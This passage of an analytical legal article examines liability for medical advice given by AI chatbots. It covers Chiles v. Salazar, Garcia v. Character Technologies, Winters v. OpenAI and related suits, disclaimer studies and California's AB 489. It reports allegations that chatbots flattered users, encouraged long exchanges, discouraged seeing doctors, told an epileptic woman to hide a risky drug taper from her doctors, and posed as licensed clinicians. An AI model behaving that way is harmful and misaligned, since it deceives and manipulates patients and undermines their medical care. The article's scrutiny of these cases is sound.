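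The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 for Chiles. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Colorado allowed her to express one view but not the opposite one, which is viewpoint discrimination, the kind of speech regulation that courts distrust most. Her being a professional and the state's calling her words a treatment did not change this. Howe (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado's ban* that the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a stricter test, without striking the law down itself.

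Haupt had argued since 2016 that advice within a professional relationship is a distinct kind of speech. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, relied heavily on that work, according to Northeastern Law Magazine's *Haupt's Scholarship Cited in Supreme Court Dissent*. Two weeks after the ruling, Haupt and the constitutional scholar Robert Post attacked it in Verfassungsblog's *Marketplace of Malpractice* (2026). They wrote that lawyers do nothing but talk, and that much of a doctor's work is also talk. Licensing, discipline, malpractice and fiduciary duties all require the state to distinguish competent from incompetent advice, which Haupt and Post consider a distinction between viewpoints. If Justice Gorsuch's lawyer drew up an invalid will, the lawyer could not answer a malpractice claim by appealing to the marketplace of ideas. Haupt and Post concluded that the Court had put this system in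 doubt.

The majority had addressed malpractice. Gorsuch reasoned that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of duty, and that this requirement leaves room for protected speech. Colorado's law, by contrast, let the state fine a counsellor or take away her licence merely for expressing a view. Malpractice law also sometimes lets patients consent to unorthodox treatment, which the Colorado law did not. The majority also treated informed consent as different, because it accompanies a physical procedure and usually requires only factual disclosures. Licensing has traditionally concerned a professional's qualifications, and in the majority's view it does not automatically give the state the right to dictate what the professional thinks.

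Yale Journal on Regulation's *Chiles v. Salazar* reads the decision as leaving intact both malpractice suits and discipline for harm to particular patients. This is the better reading for malpractice, since the majority took care to distinguish it. Jackson was less sure, and warned in a passage quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable", even through malpractice suits.

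Haupt and Post have a stronger case on discipline. A medical board can punish a doctor without proving that the advice injured anyone, so discipline lacks the safeguard the majority relied on. Haupt's 2023 proposal to discipline false advice to the public now looks especially hard to defend, because if a state cannot easily punish a counsellor for a view she expresses to her own client, it will have more trouble punishing her for a view she expresses on television.

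If Haupt and Post are right, the rules for public debate now apply to a doctor's advice to a patient, and the patient loses some of the protection that distinguishes her from someone asking a chatbot. On the majority's account, she can still sue for malpractice, and the professional relationship still matters because it creates the doctor's duty. But the First Amendment analysis depends less on that relationship than on whether the law compensates a proven injury or prohibits a point of view.

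This second account might help people injured by chatbots. A patient who sues the maker for negligence must also prove a breach of duty and an injury, so the majority's reasons for allowing malpractice suits could apply to her claim. She would still need a court to recognise the duty and to decide that a personal answer about her drugs is not public debate.

Laws that dictate what chatbots say face more difficulty. In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls the Supreme Court's Colorado decision a direct warning to states that want to require or prohibit particular AI outputs. That goes further than the Court did, since the case concerned a human counsellor and a law that favoured one viewpoint. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law regulating what health providers say without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder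 question. A rule that chatbots must mention known drug interactions seems closer to that kind of law than to Colorado's.

Colorado also conceded in court that life coaches, who need no licence, could lawfully give the advice that Chiles wanted to give. The majority cited this as a sign that her speech was not tied to any unlawful conduct. Doctors who object to a rule limiting what they tell patients could likewise point out that a chatbot is free to say what the rule forbids them to say.

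## What lawsuits and studies have shown since

In 2023, lawyers writing about patients and chatbots had no court ruling to rely on. The first important one came in May 2025, in a case about a teenager's death. The court considered whether a chatbot is a product or its output is protected speech. The answer matters to an injured patient because a product liability claim does not require a professional relationship, while the First Amendment could block a claim over protected speech.

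### Speech or product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of Sewell Setzer III at age 14. It was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, according to *AI in Health Care*, a review of the litigation by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A federal trial court in Florida refused the company's request to dismiss the case. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the ruling means a chatbot can be a product in a design-defect claim, whatever disclaimers the company puts in its terms of service. The court also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*. Tech Justice Law, which represented the family, reported that the judge also kept Google and Character.AI's two founders in the case.

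The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. It did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the boy's death. Other courts don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and the parties settled in January 2026, before any appeal. The Petrie-Flom Center sees the case as a sign that courts may soon treat AI advice as a product subject to strict liability, like a defective drug. One preliminary order is weak support for that view, and the case was not about medical advice.

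A design-defect claim is easiest to make when the harm comes from how the company built the chatbot, such as features that keep a lonely user talking. The woman who asked about Paxlovid and verapamil got one false answer, so she would have to show that it resulted from a design choice, such as letting the chatbot answer drug questions without checking a reliable database.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that law in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is unsettled on whether product liability extends from physical goods to the features of an online platform. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. A plaintiff can win on negligence without proving that the platform is a product, so people suing OpenAI usually plead both negligence and product liability.

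### *Winters v. OpenAI*

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. His account appears in Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has tested it. Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024, after two years of symptoms that doctors had largely dismissed. He used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the month before. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, the chatbot listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test the following February, it interpreted the result, asked whether it was his and offered to help with a treatment plan. He alleges that the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

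Winters alleges that the chatbot then diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It advised him to rest in a recliner and told him that his dizzy spells would not be serious until he had at least eight to ten more. On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. Hours earlier he had told the chatbot that his groin was tender, and it called this "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. According to Winters, his doctors thought that lack of movement had probably caused the clots.

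He makes eight claims. California has two tests for defective design, which are whether the product meets an ordinary consumer's expectations and whether its risks outweigh its benefits. Tech Justice Law argues that GPT-4o fails both because it flattered users, imitated human feeling, remembered personal details and encouraged long exchanges. The lawyers say a safer design was available, since OpenAI could already end conversations over copyright requests and could have done the same in a medical crisis. These allegations about the design are closer to *Garcia* than a claim about a single wrong answer would be. But for the consumer test, the lawyers argue that nobody expects a chatbot to encourage delusions during a mental-health crisis, and Winters was not hurt that way.

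The claim of unlicensed practice matters more for Haupt and Marks's distinction. California forbids anyone without a physician's certificate to practise medicine. Its courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and so caused the kind of harm from which the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff. If the court applied this rule, OpenAI would have to prove that it took due care, even though it never had a professional relationship with Winters. The rule would give him some of the protection that Haupt wanted in 2019 to attach to the service.

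But Winters first has to persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its chatbot answers a health question. In *ChatGPT Health*, a commentary from July 2026, the physician Wachter says he is not a lawyer but thinks it doesn't, because chatbots don't present themselves as credentialed and can't examine patients, order tests or prescribe. The argument from what chatbots can't do seems weak. A person without a licence who diagnosed strangers by letter and sent them treatment plans could hardly defend himself by saying he had never examined them.

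Wachter is more persuasive on causation. He considers the symptoms non-specific and doubts that resting at home would cause an embolism in a patient who could still walk. To him, the case looks more like a model giving an emotionally invested man the answers he wanted than like a misdiagnosis. Although that reading weakens the claim that the advice caused the clots, it supports the argument that flattery was a design defect. Wachter discloses that he sits on the board of a malpractice insurer and that OpenAI may support a documentary he is planning.

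It is also unclear how often the chatbot told Winters to see a doctor. Wachter says it sometimes did and sometimes discouraged him from seeing one. Hansen, in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, reads the complaint as alleging that it told him to see one only in one of the first conversations. The full chat logs should show how often it did, which could determine the outcome of the failure-to-warn claim.

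OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The FDA gives great weight to a product's intended use, but product liability law gives it less, because a maker also answers for uses it could reasonably foresee. Winters's lawyers say OpenAI has acknowledged that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for medical advice.

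### The other patients' suits

Three other suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT gave medical advice. In *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, alleges that the chatbot gave him personal advice on drug doses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the family, like Winters, pleads both defective design and unlicensed practice.

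David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental-health problems soon after he began consulting it. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California law, CBS News reports in *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

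The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI in late October 2026. Their daughter had epilepsy and feared that her medicine, lamotrigine, was affecting her English before job interviews. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to go from 400 mg to nothing in 25 days, told her to hide it from her doctors and encouraged her to continue when she had seizures. She died in February 2026. According to גואטה (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor") for the Israeli news site ynet, OpenAI replied that the version she used is no longer available and it has since improved ChatGPT's responses in urgent situations. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* confirms that this suit, too, alleges the unlicensed practice of medicine.

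Her case may be easier to prove than Winters's, because stopping an anti-seizure drug is an obvious way to bring on seizures, while the link between a recliner and a blood clot is open to dispute. OpenAI's reply also does little to protect it from liability, because a design-defect claim concerns the product as the company supplied it at the time. Rosenthal and the engineer both had doctors, so these are not simply cases of people without access to medical care. If the allegations are true, the chatbot's advice competed with an existing professional relationship.

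Published reports show no ruling so far on whether OpenAI is liable for medical advice. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against the company, mostly over suicide and delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff reports that *Winters* has joined them. The proceedings were still under way around the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

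### Disclaimers

OpenAI changed its usage policy on 29 October 2025, three months after Winters's embolism. *OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, by the law firm Hooper Lundy, describes the new policy as a ban on using ChatGPT to provide medical advice. Winters's lawyers read it as also forbidding users to get personalised medical advice for themselves unless a licensed professional is involved. On either reading, the policy restricts users but does not stop the model from answering. It may be useful to OpenAI mainly as a defence, since the company could argue that a patient who relied on the chatbot had broken the rules.

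That defence became harder to make in January 2026, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. The product invites people to upload medical records and health-app data in return for personalised recommendations, according to Lin in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. OpenAI says it is meant to support medical care, not replace it. Before importing his data into the wider release in July, Wachter saw the usual notice that ChatGPT is not a medical professional. A court could find that notice an adequate warning, but it would have more difficulty accepting that a patient misused the chatbot by asking for the personal advice the company advertised.

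Medical disclaimers from chatbots have become rarer, by one measure. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

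The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and more than half of it reflects answers to mental-health questions, 80.7% of which carried a disclaimer. The rate was only 0.3% for questions about drug safety and interactions, so the woman asking about Paxlovid would almost never have seen a disclaimer from that model.

Sharma and colleagues also used a narrow definition. They counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as that it is an AI and not qualified to give medical advice, so an answer that told the patient to see her doctor did not count.

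Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted such referrals and got a very different result. They sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers told the patient to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms continued. More urgent cases got more urgent referrals. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in the earlier study, referred patients explicitly or urgently in 89% of its answers. GPT-4o did most of the rating, including for its own answers, though its agreement with two doctors on a sample was moderate to substantial.

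A referral is probably more useful to a patient than a disclaimer, because it tells her what to do next. But Reis and colleagues excluded anyone who already had a diagnosis or was under treatment for the complaint, so their study doesn't cover people like Winters and the engineer with epilepsy. Both studies also tested single questions, while Winters alleges that the warnings faded over months of conversation. Neither study measured whether a warning changes what patients do.

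Disclaimers have not declined steadily in newer models. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet attached a disclaimer to every answer to a text question but to none when the question involved an image. Patients may be least able to check the answers to image questions.

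### Chatbots that pose as clinicians

California has gone beyond disclaimers with AB 489, a law in force since January 2026. The state already allowed only licence holders to use titles and phrases that imply a healthcare licence. AB 489 lets the state enforce those rules against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also forbids these companies to use any term, in advertising or in the chatbot's output, that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. A separate law, SB 243, requires companion chatbots to have protocols for users at risk of suicide.

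AB 489 would clearly cover a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over that kind of claim in May 2026, under the state's existing medical practice act. Kentucky had sued the company in January, alleging that some of its chatbots called themselves licensed mental-health professionals while advising minors, according to Etkin and Joralemon.

Winters also relies on AB 489, but the law took effect about six months after his injury, and his lawyers do not point to an occasion when ChatGPT claimed to have a licence. They argue that its confident tone and use of his medical history implied one, which would make almost any detailed answer unlawful. The law seems to let a company offer medical advice as long as it is honest that the chatbot is a machine. That protects patients from fraud, but labelling the Paxlovid answer as machine-generated would not have made it less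 dangerous.

### How good the advice is

The best evidence on patients who use chatbots without a doctor comes from a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, published in 2026. Researchers wrote ten medical scenarios and asked participants to work out what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest, the control group, used their usual source, typically a search engine. Lin reports that when the researchers typed in the full scenarios themselves, the chatbots identified 95% of the conditions. When participants described the scenarios in their own words, the figure fell to 34%, no better than in the control group.

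Much of the trouble arose in the conversation, where participants often left out details that the chatbot needed and small changes in wording could produce very different advice. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. Wachter says he would not answer a patient who was short of breath without first asking about chest pain, cough, fever and swollen legs. A doctor who takes a poor history can be negligent, but no court has yet decided what a reasonable chatbot must ask.

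The figures for what to do next are at least as important as the fall in diagnosis, which gets most of the attention. The chatbots recommended the right course of action in 56% of cases when given the full scenario and in 44% when participants described it. Better questioning alone would therefore have left many people with the wrong advice.

The study tested GPT-4o (the model in Winters's case), Llama 3 and Command R+, which all dated from spring 2024 and were old by the time it appeared. The participants were acting out a scenario, and someone who is actually ill might volunteer more information, or panic and volunteer less.

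A second 2026 study tested ChatGPT Health itself, soon after its launch. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and compared its advice on urgency with the judgment of three physicians. The chatbot did well on moderately urgent cases. But it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, and sometimes advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within hours, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that could wait. Lin adds that its crisis message was less likely to appear when a suicidal patient had named a method. The cases gave the chatbot all the relevant facts, so poor questioning can't explain its errors.

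OpenAI has since replaced the underlying models. In May 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff, it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant had cut factual problems in health answers by 71%, after more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. By July, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5.5 for free users and GPT-5.6 for paying ones. Wachter asked ChatGPT Health whether he should take daily aspirin after a brief neurological episode, given an earlier brain bleed and a low platelet count. It found the relevant records and reached much the same conclusion as two expert physicians. The answer is impressive, but Wachter is a doctor who knew what to ask and had his full records loaded. Someone would have to repeat the UK study with newer models to find out how much ordinary patients have gained.

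Wachter wants regulators to assess patient-facing AI much as they assess doctors, by looking at its training and its results on standardised tests, along with privacy and bias. This resembles Haupt's 2019 proposal that a system should need a licence before it advises anyone unsupervised. The UK study suggests that a useful test would have to include patients who forget to mention things, because a chatbot that named 95% of the conditions from written cases would pass most examinations.
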